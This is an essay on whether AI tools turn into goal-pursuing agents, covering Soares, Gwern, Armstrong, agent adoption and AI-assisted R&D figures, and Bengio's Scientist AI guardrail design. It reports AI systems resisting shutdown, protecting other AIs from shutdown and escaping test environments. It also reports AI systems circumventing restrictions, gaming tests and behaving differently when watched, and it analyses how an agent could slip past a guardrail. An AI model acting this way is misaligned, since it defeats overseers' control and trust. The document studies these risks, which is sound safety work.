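Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, makes the stronger claim that an AI good at large engineering projects will keep returning to its target when something unexpected happens. Such projects constantly run into surprises, and a system that drifted to a new target at each one would never finish. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares (2023) calls this persistence "wanting" in a purely behavioural sense. An AI wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. A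 chess program that wins however its opponent moves wants checkmate in this sense, whatever is going on inside it.

He adds, with less argument, that an AI's target may not be the one its developers intended. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans came to want good food and company, and then invented birth control. An AI that is skilled at getting round obstacles and has acquired an unintended target may treat an attempt to switch it off as another obstacle.

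In a comment that a reader quoted under the post, Soares explained why, for hard tasks, a user can't ask a tool for the whole plan in advance and then close the program. If a project involves 20 experiments and each has ten possible outcomes, a complete plan has 10²⁰ branches. A chess program likewise can't list all its moves before the game begins. Someone has to keep consulting the planner as results come in, or the plan has to include a planner that runs by itself.

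Another commenter replied that consulting the planner repeatedly is not a big problem. After each result, a person can ask which action would now do most to achieve X, and the same system would answer just as well about Y. The persistence then comes from the person asking, who can change the questions. Companies already pursue ten-year plans through employees who may be thinking only of their next review. A defender of Soares agreed that this arrangement would be safe but said that it would still count as wanting, and that whether people can see and control what a system wants is a separate question.

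This defence makes the claim much less alarming. The danger Soares describes comes from a target that survives the user's attempts to change it. Skill at long tasks does not by itself give a model such a target, though training might. The commenters who made the objection were discussing models that mostly imitated human text and took their aims from instructions anyone could read. One of them accepted that the objection would be less reassuring if most of the skill came from reinforcement learning, which developers have since come to rely on much more.

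*Aren't AIs just tools?* makes that connection directly, stating that AIs "tend to get more driven" as developers train them to be more effective. Besides the cheating on programming tests, the book's website mentions that OpenAI's model o1 got out of its test environment to repair a broken test. These cases show that training can produce resourceful behaviour that nobody asked for. They are weaker evidence of a lasting target, because each took place within a single assigned task. Testing for goals that persist across tasks requires different experiments.

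The record of the original debate is mixed. A few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, West (2023) asked which side had been right in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* One commenter, JP Addison, thought both had been fairly wrong, because AI had become much more general than the defenders of tools expected but remained "extremely non-agentic". Evaluators had needed to coax GPT-4 into showing even rudimentary initiative. Another commenter, Habryka, disagreed, citing conversations in which the chatbot Sydney urged users not to shut it down. Daniel Kokotajlo thought AI was heading towards agents by default, and promised to admit a serious error if the leading systems were still basically autocomplete in five years. He will not have to, because tens of millions of people now use agents every week.

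The systems of 2023 show that broad knowledge can arrive well before much initiative, which surprised Addison. They do not refute Soares, because they were also bad at long tasks, as he pointed out at the time. A later reviewer of Soares's post observed that the models were not trying hard to achieve long-term goals on their own, which reassured people worried about AI and gave people investing in it a problem to solve. The reviewer thought the post ignored several grounds for hope. An AI might want to act with integrity as well as finish its task, or developers might design its wants so that they never favour turning on its users. People could also keep a human in the loop and decline to build systems that pursue long-term goals on their own, if they could resist the economic pressure to do otherwise.

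## The case that tools are turned into agents

Even if tools are safe, people may turn them into agents. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, since revised), Gwern Branwen argued that they would, for two reasons. A system that acts is worth more to its owner than one that only advises, and a system that can choose its own actions also gets better at answering questions. The pressure comes from customers, firms and armies, so the "want" in the title is figurative.

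### The cost of waiting for a person

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the gain from speeding up one part of a process. If that part takes up a fraction p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Gwern's example is a share-trading program with a human overseer who accounts for half the delay in each decision. If a decision takes one second, making the program ten times faster cuts that to 0.55 seconds, so the firm trades about 1.8 times as fast. Improving the program alone can never make the firm trade more than twice as fast.

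Removing the overseer has a much larger effect, and the effect grows as the program improves. At the start, it cuts the time per decision from 1 second to 0.5, a factor of 2. After the tenfold improvement, it cuts the time from 0.55 seconds to 0.05, a factor of 11. So every improvement in the program increases the incentive to remove the overseer, and a firm may accept an agent that is worse than the overseer in other ways.

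The calculation matters only where speed is valuable. A surgeon can spend ten minutes checking a program's plan for next week's operation without delaying anyone. But Gwern also expects human overseers to stop contributing much. He cites "advanced chess", in which people play with a program's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, he writes, a growing share of games were won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes just a misclick.

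He adds that customers rarely want information for its own sake. Someone who asks for directions wants to be at the destination, and good directions are a substitute. YouTube once chose its recommendations by predicting the next video a viewer would watch, then switched to a reinforcement learning method that also takes into account what happens after the recommendation. A lead author of that work called it YouTube's biggest launch improvement in two years. Viewers still choose what to click, so in this case commercial pressure changed how engineers trained the system but not its tool-like display.

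### Choosing what to compute, read and test

Gwern's second argument is that a system can learn from fewer examples if it chooses each one based on earlier results. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature at which a plastic softens, somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees, to the nearest tenth of a degree. If a technician fixes all the tests in advance, one for each tenth of a degree, the job takes about 1,000 tests. If the technician chooses each test after seeing the last result, they can start at 50 degrees, discard half the range, and repeat. Ten tests are then enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Statisticians have proved similar results for simple learning problems, where choosing examples this way reduces the number needed for an error of ε from around 1/ε to around log(1/ε).

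A program that learns only from a fixed set of data can't do this, and it inherits the gaps in the data. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes Go programs that had learned only from records of human games. They could respond badly to certain hopeless strategies because no human player had tried them. DeepMind's AlphaGo first reached professional level by learning to predict human moves. It then became better than any human by playing against itself.

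These are good reasons to let a system choose, but Gwern counts many things as actions, including which parts of an input a network focuses on, how long it keeps computing and which examples it trains on next. Today's language models all do the first, and it gives them no power over anything outside the computer. A system can make thousands of such choices and still only report an answer, so a tool could make most of the choices Gwern lists. The exception is running experiments in the outside world, which Karnofsky would have had people approve.

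A system can also be trained as an agent and then used as a tool. AlphaGo had to play millions of moves to become so strong, but afterwards its owners could have it show the best move for someone else to play. Gwern's argument therefore supports training systems as agents much more strongly than it supports using them as agents. Whether such training leaves the finished model with a goal is a separate question.

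### The superset proof

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate, and then it is a tool. Let V(π) be how well a system does when it follows a policy π, a rule that fixes what it does in every situation. Every policy open to a tool is also open to an agent, so

max V(π) over agent policies ≥ max V(π) over tool policies.

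The inequality is correct, but it does not prove that agents are strictly better. Gwern grants that a reader could accept the proof and still think agents and tools are equally intelligent. He also says the agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and must run long enough to gain more from its experiments than it loses by running them.

The proof also compares the best possible policies, while developers get whatever policy training finds. Suppose a shop uses a program to order stock. As an adviser, the program earns the shop £10 a day. As an agent, it earns £15 on 99 days out of 100, but on the other day it places an order that loses £1,000, which an ideal agent would have recognised as a mistake and not placed. The agent's average is 0.99 × 15 − 0.01 × 1,000, or £4.85 a day, so the shop should keep the adviser.

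But if somebody else bears the £1,000 loss, the shop's own average is £14.85 and it will choose the agent. So the economic argument can hold even where agents do more harm than good overall, and liability law is one obvious way to change the outcome.

### The tool as part of its own best plan

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong reached a similar conclusion in *Tools want to become agents* by considering what a tool would recommend. Suppose a charity asks a planning tool for the best way to wipe out malaria with its money, staff and contacts. The tool is also one of the charity's resources, and it may be cleverer than anyone on the staff, so a plan that puts it in charge of the programme could easily beat one that consults it once. Armstrong concluded that for almost any goal the best plan would be "turn me into an agent AI with that goal", and that the cleverer the tool, the better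 this plan would be.

The plan could turn the tool into an agent without saying so openly. It might include copying the tool's software into an agent as one step among hundreds. Or it might have the staff consult the tool constantly and always follow its recommendations, which makes it an agent in practice.

One commenter objected that a tool told to do a limited task and then stop would not create an agent that carried on. The reply was that "suggest a plan and stop" limits how long the tool runs but not what the plan contains. Others complained that nobody had defined the system under discussion. The response was that this was a toy example, and that working out how far it applied to real systems would be a much longer project.

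Armstrong's argument applies only to a planner that searches very broadly and knows enough about itself to include itself in the search. Google Maps does neither, but language models are trained on a great deal of text about language models. The charity also has to approve the plan, and can remove the step it dislikes if it notices that step. Armstrong suggested that the tool might hide the step, but only if its programmers had given it preferences, which Karnofsky's tool lacks. Soon after chat models became popular, programmers thought of turning them into agents without needing a tool to suggest it.

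### The forecasts and what followed

Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that a tool should be the default picture of how artificial general intelligence would work. This was a good forecast for the chat models of 2022 and 2023. One commenter replying to West in 2023 gave Karnofsky credit for it, but thought Gwern was turning out to be right in the end, because people were already turning the models into agents as fast as they could.

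Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how the company's engineers moved from tools to agents. Between 2023 and 2025, they copied snippets from chatbots into their text editors. They then used agents that edited whole files, and now they use agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In March 2024, Anthropic's best model had a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a person about four minutes. At the same success rate, the task length rose to an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that.

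The same essay comes close to testing the economic argument. The amount of code that each Anthropic engineer added per day was flat from 2021 to 2024, then began to climb in 2025, when Claude began to run code instead of only suggesting it. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was adding eight times as much per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain, and the models were also improving over the same months, so the ability to act can't explain all of the increase. Anthropic also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, as Amdahl's law would predict, and an automated reviewer now reads every proposed change as well.

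Other figures show the same trend. In Anthropic's September 2025 Economic Index report, 77% of business use through its programming interface was automation, in which the user hands over the task, compared with about half of use on its chat site. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. That estimate measures supply and doesn't directly show how much of the capacity people use for agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures use within the company. It reports that until June its researchers' agents ran for fewer total hours than the researchers worked, but that by mid-August the agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday.

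So Gwern was right that development would move from tools towards agents, though chat models still have many more users than agents do. His argument about intelligence has a more mixed record. He wrote that a tool learning from a fixed set of data could not bootstrap itself, yet GPT-3 and GPT-4 acquired very broad abilities mainly by predicting a fixed collection of text. Later gains on long tasks fit his view better, since developers now train models by reinforcement learning in containers, which are closed-off computing environments where a model can run code and see what happens.

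Some fears about agents have eased. Before language models, Soares used the example of a machine told to fill a cauldron to illustrate how hard it is to specify even a simple goal without disaster. A commenter replying to West pointed out that a robot built on a language model would probably just fill the cauldron, because the model can infer what people leave unsaid. Another commenter answered that this wouldn't matter if someone trained a system to pursue one simple goal desperately.

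Common sense has not stopped agents from acting in ways their developers did not intend, though. *AI正自主制造下一代AI？* (胡, 2026) recounts that the OpenAI agent that broke out of a test this summer got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the containers it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, says that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. A tool could have suggested any of these actions, but someone else would have had to take them.

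### Three meanings of "no self-improvement"

People who call a system safe because it can't improve itself may have any of three situations in mind.

In the most literal form of self-improvement, a model changes its own weights while in use. Nobody could then rely on earlier safety tests, because the model they tested would have changed. This can't happen in ordinary chat products, because their weights are frozen.

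In another, a tool proposes changes to its own design and people decide whether to make them, which fits the limited rounds of improvement that Karnofsky would have allowed. People can test each new version before they use it, so safety depends on how good the tests are. As with any other loop that includes a person, there is pressure to remove the person to save time. If the program needs an hour to work out each improvement and people need a week (168 hours) to test it, a developer who skipped testing could go 169 times as fast.

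The remaining possibility is a frozen model that helps to build its successor. By the strictest definition the model doesn't improve itself, but its laboratory produces a better model sooner, and that model helps to build the next one. Drexler expected AI progress to speed up in this way, and it is the form of self-improvement that is now happening.

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September the company published a broader index, which rates each kind of AI research and development by how much of the work Claude does. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Claude "led" 26% of the total by August. 胡 adds that the share had been below 1% in February, that about 30,000 agents were running at once on the company's main internal platform,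 and that Claude was not yet fully autonomous in any kind of work on the list. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and acknowledged that a model may miss the kind of mistake it makes itself.

The most useful outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. They tentatively attribute 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. If the contributions simply add up, the pace without that help would have been about 1.2 times the old one. The twofold estimate is loose, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 with different analyses of the benchmarks and falling to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders can't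 check much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

For now AI mostly assists. According to a summary of the assessment by Globaia, AI cannot yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. In Anthropic's tests, its models did better at carrying out research than at directing it. Asked to make a small training program run faster, Claude achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and a 52-fold one in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic also gave its models real research sessions and asked them for the next step. When the researcher had made a strong choice, a judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. At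 OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed someone to step in at least once.

People disagree about where this is heading. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its successors unaided, less than a year away, but he stressed that the estimates could be wrong. Scientific American reported that Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told his followers that the big companies were jumping on a "hype train". One reason to discount what users report about themselves is that, in a survey published in May by METR (2026), the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI but put the increase in the value of the work at between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's doubling is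 harder to dismiss because it rests on the measured performance of models, though only for tasks with clear answers.

A ban on programs that rewrite themselves would not prevent this process, because each model in the chain could have frozen weights and do nothing except write code for people to read. People would still have less time to study one model before the next arrives. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July to be low, but described it as plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic warns that rare misalignment in today's models could compound as they build their successors. A tool without goals would have none to pass on, but an error in its code could still end up in the next model.

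### Whether rules could keep tools as tools

A defender of tools can accept nearly all of this and reply that it is not evidence that a tool is dangerous while it remains one. People turned chat models into agents and the agents then broke into systems, which is a reason to leave chat models as they are. This reply is sound against the economic argument, which concerns what people will build. It works less well against Gwern's observation that users check a tool less the more they trust it. If a user approves every suggestion without reading it, the system is still nominally a tool, but the result is much the same as if it had acted alone.

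Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop the adoption" of agents, but he expects that the pressure to adopt them will never go away. Airlines still put pilots in the cockpit, although he doubts that they make flights safer on balance, so a strict rule can keep people in the loop for decades after machines could do most of the work. Military drones are a less reassuring precedent, because the Pentagon had promised to keep a person in every decision to fire, but by 2019, he writes, it had begun to discuss in its papers autonomous weapons that people would only audit afterwards.

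The campaigners who want AI to remain a tool favour liability for developers. This would work in the example of the shop, because whoever chose the agent would bear the £1,000 loss. It would work less well for harm that is too large for any company to pay for, or that nobody can trace.

OpenAI's account of its summer gives some idea of how a laboratory responds to a rule. On 7 August it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the next week the computing power devoted to Astra-class models fell by a further 59%, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the loss. If a rule covered only one kind of agent, researchers would probably move to another kind. If it covered all agents, the nearest substitute might be tools, which is what the campaigners want.

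Enforcing such a rule would be hard. Anthropic argues that a pause in AI development would require several leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. It also argues that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. A scaffold is even easier to hide, because it can be a few pages of ordinary code on a private computer. Rules for large companies could stop them from selling agents to millions of people, but could not stop anyone from running a downloaded model in a loop. On Epoch AI's measure of hacking ability, the best downloadable model in October 2026 was six to seven months behind the best closed ones.

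## The case that freedom from goals must be built in by design

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, agrees with Karnofsky that a capable system without goals would be far safer than an agent. But he argues that training puts goals into today's chat models, and that a system will lack goals only if its designers choose the data and the training method to keep them out. He founded LawZero, a non-profit, to develop a design he calls Scientist AI.

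In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) described the design without equations. One part, a world model, would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. They hoped the system would speed up scientific research, check the actions of AI agents and help people build more intelligent systems safely. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) then gave a mathematical argument for its safety in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

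### How goals get into ordinary language models

People often write to get something, such as a refund, a vote or sympathy. A model that learns to continue their text also learns how people pursue such aims, including how they lie and how they try to stay alive. On the simulator view, the aims belong to the characters in the text, not to the network. This does little to reassure Bengio, because users can consult only the characters. If someone asks an ordinary model whether a herbal remedy works, it gives an answer that a person might give, which could be false because people say false things for many reasons.

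In an interview published in May 2026 by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Bengio cited some experiments in which models disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AI systems from shutdown. It was not clear how this helped the models earn reward or reach any other goal, but people often protect those like themselves, so he inferred that the models had learned the behaviour from human text. This inference works by elimination, and later training might have produced the behaviour in some other way. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* also cites an Anthropic finding that training a model on text that mentions bad behaviour makes the model more likely to behave that way.

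A separate problem is that training on approval can teach a model to flatter, because it scores answers by how people react to them. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the text the model first learned from contained no flattery.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, was surprised that Bengio put so much weight on imitation when companies deliberately train agents to pursue goals. Bengio replied that he worried about both. He acknowledged that the companies' own fixes might work, but some models can now tell when they are being tested and behave differently, which makes good test results hard to trust. He would not accept even a 1% chance of catastrophe.

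### From raw text to a guarded answer

The design starts with the training data. Software rewrites each piece of text so that its format shows whether it records a fact or only a claim. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a record of who said it and when. For example, the Flat Earth Society's website says that the Earth is accelerating upwards. The software changes this to "The Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upwards", which is true whether or not the society is right.

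The system then has to explain why people made these claims. Whenever the data contain "someone claimed X", one possible explanation must be that X is true. The system can also consider others, such as that the speaker was mistaken or was selling something. Whether X is true is a hidden variable, which the system has to estimate because the data do not show it directly.

Bayes' rule gives the right size for the estimate. Take a company that says its paint contains no lead, and suppose (all these numbers are invented) that 70% of such paints are lead-free. Suppose also that a company would make the claim 95% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. Then

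P(lead-free | claim) = (0.95 × 0.7) / (0.95 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3) ≈ 0.79.

The claim raises the probability only from 70% to 79%, because companies with lead in their paint often make the same claim. If it came from a laboratory that passes leaded paint only, say, 2% of the time, the probability would rise to 99%.

The central component, called the Predictor, is a neural network that learns to give such answers for any statement in ordinary language. Asked whether it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, it might return 0.05. Its target is the Bayesian posterior,

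Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

which is the probability of statement y given context x and the whole data set Dₙ, starting from prior beliefs P₀ that favour simple explanations. For a hard question, a second learned component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor rates each one, and the system averages over several such sets. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the model, and never on what the answers will bring about. An honest Predictor in this sense can still be wrong.

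To keep the Predictor honest, LawZero requires consequence-invariant training, in which no candidate Predictor gains an advantage from what its answers cause after release. LawZero explains the need for this with a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who wants to forecast the result accurately. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly. A forecasting system has a similar incentive to make its forecasts come true if developers reward it for accuracy after people have read them. So the data set must stay fixed during training, and developers may not choose between saved versions of the network by how their forecasts turned out in use. By the same rule, a company could not choose a version because its customers liked it best.

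The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers if someone asks. The rule only prevents training from favouring answers that have particular effects. The mathematical version uses symmetry. Let σ be any relabelling of future events that leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in tomorrow's coin tosses. The training score J must satisfy

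J(Q) = J(σQ)

for every Predictor Q, so training cannot prefer a Predictor that nudges the coin towards heads over its mirror image. Bengio and colleagues also work through a case in which a counter moves left or right at random and published forecasts affect the odds. A Predictor that itself has the symmetry cannot steer the counter to +5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally hard towards −5. But it could hold the counter at 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on whether the outcome in question has equally likely alternatives.

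Finally, a scaffold decides whether to release the answer. It asks the Predictor how likely some specified harm H is if the user receives the answer, and how likely H is if the user receives nothing. It withholds the answer if

log-odds(H | release) − log-odds(H | withhold) ≥ α,

where α is a limit that people choose. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, and also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. If the chance without an answer were 1% (an invented figure), release would multiply the odds of harm by about 42. The scaffold returns "noprediction" instead. This rule assumes that silence is the safe choice, which it may not be for a doctor who urgently needs to know a dose.

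Some forecasts change what they forecast, so several different answers would each come true if released. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice among them to the scaffold, which follows written rules that people can audit. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) proposes a rule that removes the choice by reporting a set of values.

### The bound on dangerous Predictors

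Training involves chance, from the random starting weights onwards, so the same method could produce many different Predictors. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of the harm H by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering at all. In practice, such a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in the right places, so that the guardrail let harmful answers through. Their main theorem is

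probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Suppose we sort all the networks that random starting weights could produce into narrow bands by how far their answers are from the posterior. R_shell is the largest fraction of any band that is dangerous. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase the dangerous fraction within any band.

As a hypothetical example, if at most one network in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training makes dangerous networks up to 1,000 times as common, the probability of getting one is at most 1,000 × 1/1,000,000,000, or one in a million. If the multiplier, C_bad, were a billion instead of 1,000, the bound would be 1, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

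The proof is short. In each band, the dangerous fraction starts at no more than R_shell, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad, so it ends at no more than C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it cannot exceed that bound either. Whether the theorem is reassuring depends on the sizes of C_bad and R_shell, which nobody knows how to calculate.

The argument that R_shell is tiny rests on how many errors a dangerous Predictor has to coordinate. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) compared this with the board game Go. If only one move in 100 is good enough and a player needs about 100 good moves, random play wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. The 2026 paper gives a similar example of a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users. The Predictor would have to misjudge perhaps 100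 messages to each user as safe. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all.

Bengio and colleagues offer that figure only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. But the example is reassuring almost entirely because it treats the mistakes as independent. All of a network's answers come from the same weights, so one fault can affect thousands of them. If one network in a million generally underrates the harm that chatbots do, that network makes all 10,000 mistakes, and at least one network in a million is dangerous.

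They recognise a related weakness in an appendix. Dangerous Predictors might be fairly common in a band if a network can make the errors that matter for safety with little effect on its training score. To prevent this, they require a minimum share of the training questions to be about the relevant harm.

The case for a small C_bad is that training receives no signal about which networks are dangerous, so it could favour them only by accident. Such accidents are possible because training favours some networks over others that score equally well. For example, if networks that plan ahead are easier for training to reach, and some of them plan in harmful ways, C_bad could be large even though nobody rewarded harm. Consequence-invariance removes an important reason to expect a large C_bad, but it does not determine C_bad's value.

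Bengio and colleagues suggest testing the claim that R_shell is small by training many networks from different random starts and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it, partly because random networks that score as well as trained ones are too rare to sample.

A simpler result does not depend on C_bad being small. With enough computing power, the Predictor should approach the posterior, and the system is then safe if the guardrail would be adequate with the posterior's estimates. This is the basis for the 2025 paper's claim that a Scientist AI would become safer with more computing power, whereas present systems seem to become more prone to deception. But the result applies only in the limit, so it does not show that a Predictor is safe if someone stopped training it early to save money.

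### What the theorem excludes and what nobody has built

The theorem addresses misalignment, one of the four kinds of harm that Shah and colleagues distinguish. It does not cover people using an honest Predictor to do harm, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, agents built on top of the Predictor, or groups of interacting Predictors. Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has rigged the data or the prior, and they leave deliberately misleading questions to future work.

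Some parts of the design are also less developed than others. For several, the 2026 paper states what a finished system would have to do but gives no method for doing it.

| Part | What the 2026 paper provides | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Marking facts and claims | Rules for the format | A program that applies them reliably to a full training set |
| Hidden variables | A rule that "X is true" must be among the explanations of a claim | Evidence that these variables keep their ordinary meaning |
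| Predictor | A requirement that only the posterior gets a perfect training score | An efficient way to approximate the posterior |
| Consequence-invariant training | A definition and a suggested construction | A proof that the construction meets the definition |
| Guardrail | A rule for withholding answers | A description of the harms, and a check on the total risk |

The suggested method for consequence-invariant training splits the score into two parts. One trains the network's beliefs about the past and how the world works, and the other trains its predictions about the future to follow from those beliefs. The software blocks the second part from changing the beliefs. Bengio and colleagues have not yet analysed whether this method satisfies their own definition, which they say would be hard to test from outside by looking at a Predictor's answers.

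### Hidden optimisers and unspoken knowledge

A network trained only to predict might still develop a learned optimiser, a process that runs its own search for its own objective. Bengio and colleagues do not claim to rule this out. They reply that an optimiser is dangerous only if it distorts the right answers in a coordinated way, and the theorem already counts any Predictor that does this as dangerous, whether the cause is an optimiser or a series of unlucky errors. The algebra supports this reply, but an optimiser is the kind of single cause that would coordinate thousands of errors.

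They also argue that an optimiser would have trouble hiding, because the Explainer has to put its reasons into words and the Predictor has to rate each one. An explanation that mentions a scheming agent would alert anyone who read it, and one that leaves the agent out should fit badly with the system's other estimates.

This leads to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to get a model to report what it has learned when its outputs need not reflect it. In his talk, Bengio argued that a partial solution is enough for safety. The Predictor treats a statement as true, false or unknown. It may answer "unknown" about something that its weights in some sense contain, but training should make its confident answers reliable. People can then treat every "unknown" as a possible danger. Questions about future harm have no certain answer, so Bengio would instead ask whether the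 probability of harm lies in some range, such as 90% to 95%, because that question has a true or false answer.

When an audience member asked which part might prove hardest, Bengio named the meaning of the hidden variables, which might drift. In the paint example, the system might learn a variable that it labels "this paint is lead-free" but that really tracks "this paint would pass an inspection". The two agree in nearly all the data but differ when a manufacturer has bribed the inspector, which is when the answer matters most. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to learn the ordinary meaning because a single variable with that meaning explains more of the data, from blood tests to lawsuits. That is plausible for lead in paint but less so for something like a person's true intentions, which nobody measures directly. The 2026 paper concedes that it only partly solves the ELK problem,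 and that some beliefs might never be expressed in words.

### What the guardrail has to know

A guardrail can stop only the harms that its Predictor can predict. A perfect Predictor trained on everything chemists knew in 1930 would have let through the recipe for CFCs, the refrigerants that later turned out to damage the ozone layer. This would not count as a failure under the theorem, which measures danger by the posterior's estimates rather than by what actually happens. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that whether the data contain enough information about the relevant hazards is a separate question. Where the data contain even weak evidence of a hazard, the posterior should assign it some probability, and a cautious limit would then lead the scaffold to withhold the answer.

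Small risks can also add up. Suppose that each answer raises the log-odds of some disaster by 0.01, which is under the limit for a single answer, and that the increases add. After 1,000 answers the total is 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and raises a one-in-a-million chance to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume that the whole sequence of approved answers stays within the overall limit. They suggest giving the system a fixed risk budget, but leave the details for later.

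The guardrail also needs a description of the harms. The 2026 paper concedes that writing one that could withstand a powerful optimiser looking for loopholes might amount to solving the alignment problem. It argues that the description doesn't have to be that good, because only the guardrail uses it and nothing trains the Predictor to get around it. This argument works for a Predictor that only answers questions, but not if the guardrail has to restrain an agent that is looking for ways past it.

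### Using the Predictor with agents

Bengio nevertheless intends the Predictor to be used first for restraining agents. In the May interview he described it as a filter between an existing agent and the world, which would estimate the harm from each proposed action and block the dangerous ones. The filter does not need goals to do this, since it only has to estimate probabilities. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of an agent that wants to install a software patch. The Predictor would estimate how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness, and fixed limits would then determine whether the agent could go ahead. They present the filter as one safeguard alongside ordinary access controls and independent monitoring.

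Bengio then wants to build an agent out of the Predictor. A program could use it to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then carry out the action with the best estimate. This is close to Karnofsky's calculation with the "execute" step put back. Bengio told Wiblin that in earlier talks he had concentrated too much on systems that are not agents, when the world is demanding agents.

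An agent may find the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000 (another invented figure), it will almost certainly block a single harmful proposal, but an agent that tries 10,000 different ones has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Bengio proposes that the Predictor estimate the uncertainty of each of its answers, so that the system can reject any action for which the uncertainty is too high. This helps if the estimated uncertainty is high when the Predictor's answers are wrong. He said that the same kind of mathematics could give guarantees for an agent, but the 2026 paper leaves agents to future work.

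Bengio and colleagues also use this design to answer the objection that a system that only predicts cannot compete. They would put any planning, web searches or experiments into the scaffold, where people can read the code, and keep the Predictor's own training free of feedback from the world. Critics doubt that such a system can learn as well as one that acts, because watching events is often not enough to establish what causes what. Cities with more ice cream sales also have more drownings, for example, but someone who had only those two figures could not tell that hot weather caused both. The training data include the results of many past experiments, which reduces this handicap. It would matter most in new areas of research, where those experiments do not yet exist.

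Bengio thinks a Scientist AI might even be more capable than present models, because its training is aimed at the truth. Wiblin doubted this because, if it were true, companies would be investing in it. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition kept companies focused on small changes to their current methods. By the spring LawZero had raised about $35 million, whereas a Predictor on the scale of the leading models would cost billions. Other critics worry that a Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter. This concern is serious because leading companies already use their models for much of the work on the next ones. Bengio's most urgent request to those companies was not to let AI systems they cannot trust design their successors.

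So far the case rests on theory. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no trained Predictor. The only experiment listed there tested ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion weights. These models could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal signals, often with perfect accuracy. This result is relevant to whether a model could tell that it is in training, but it does not test the new design. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components.

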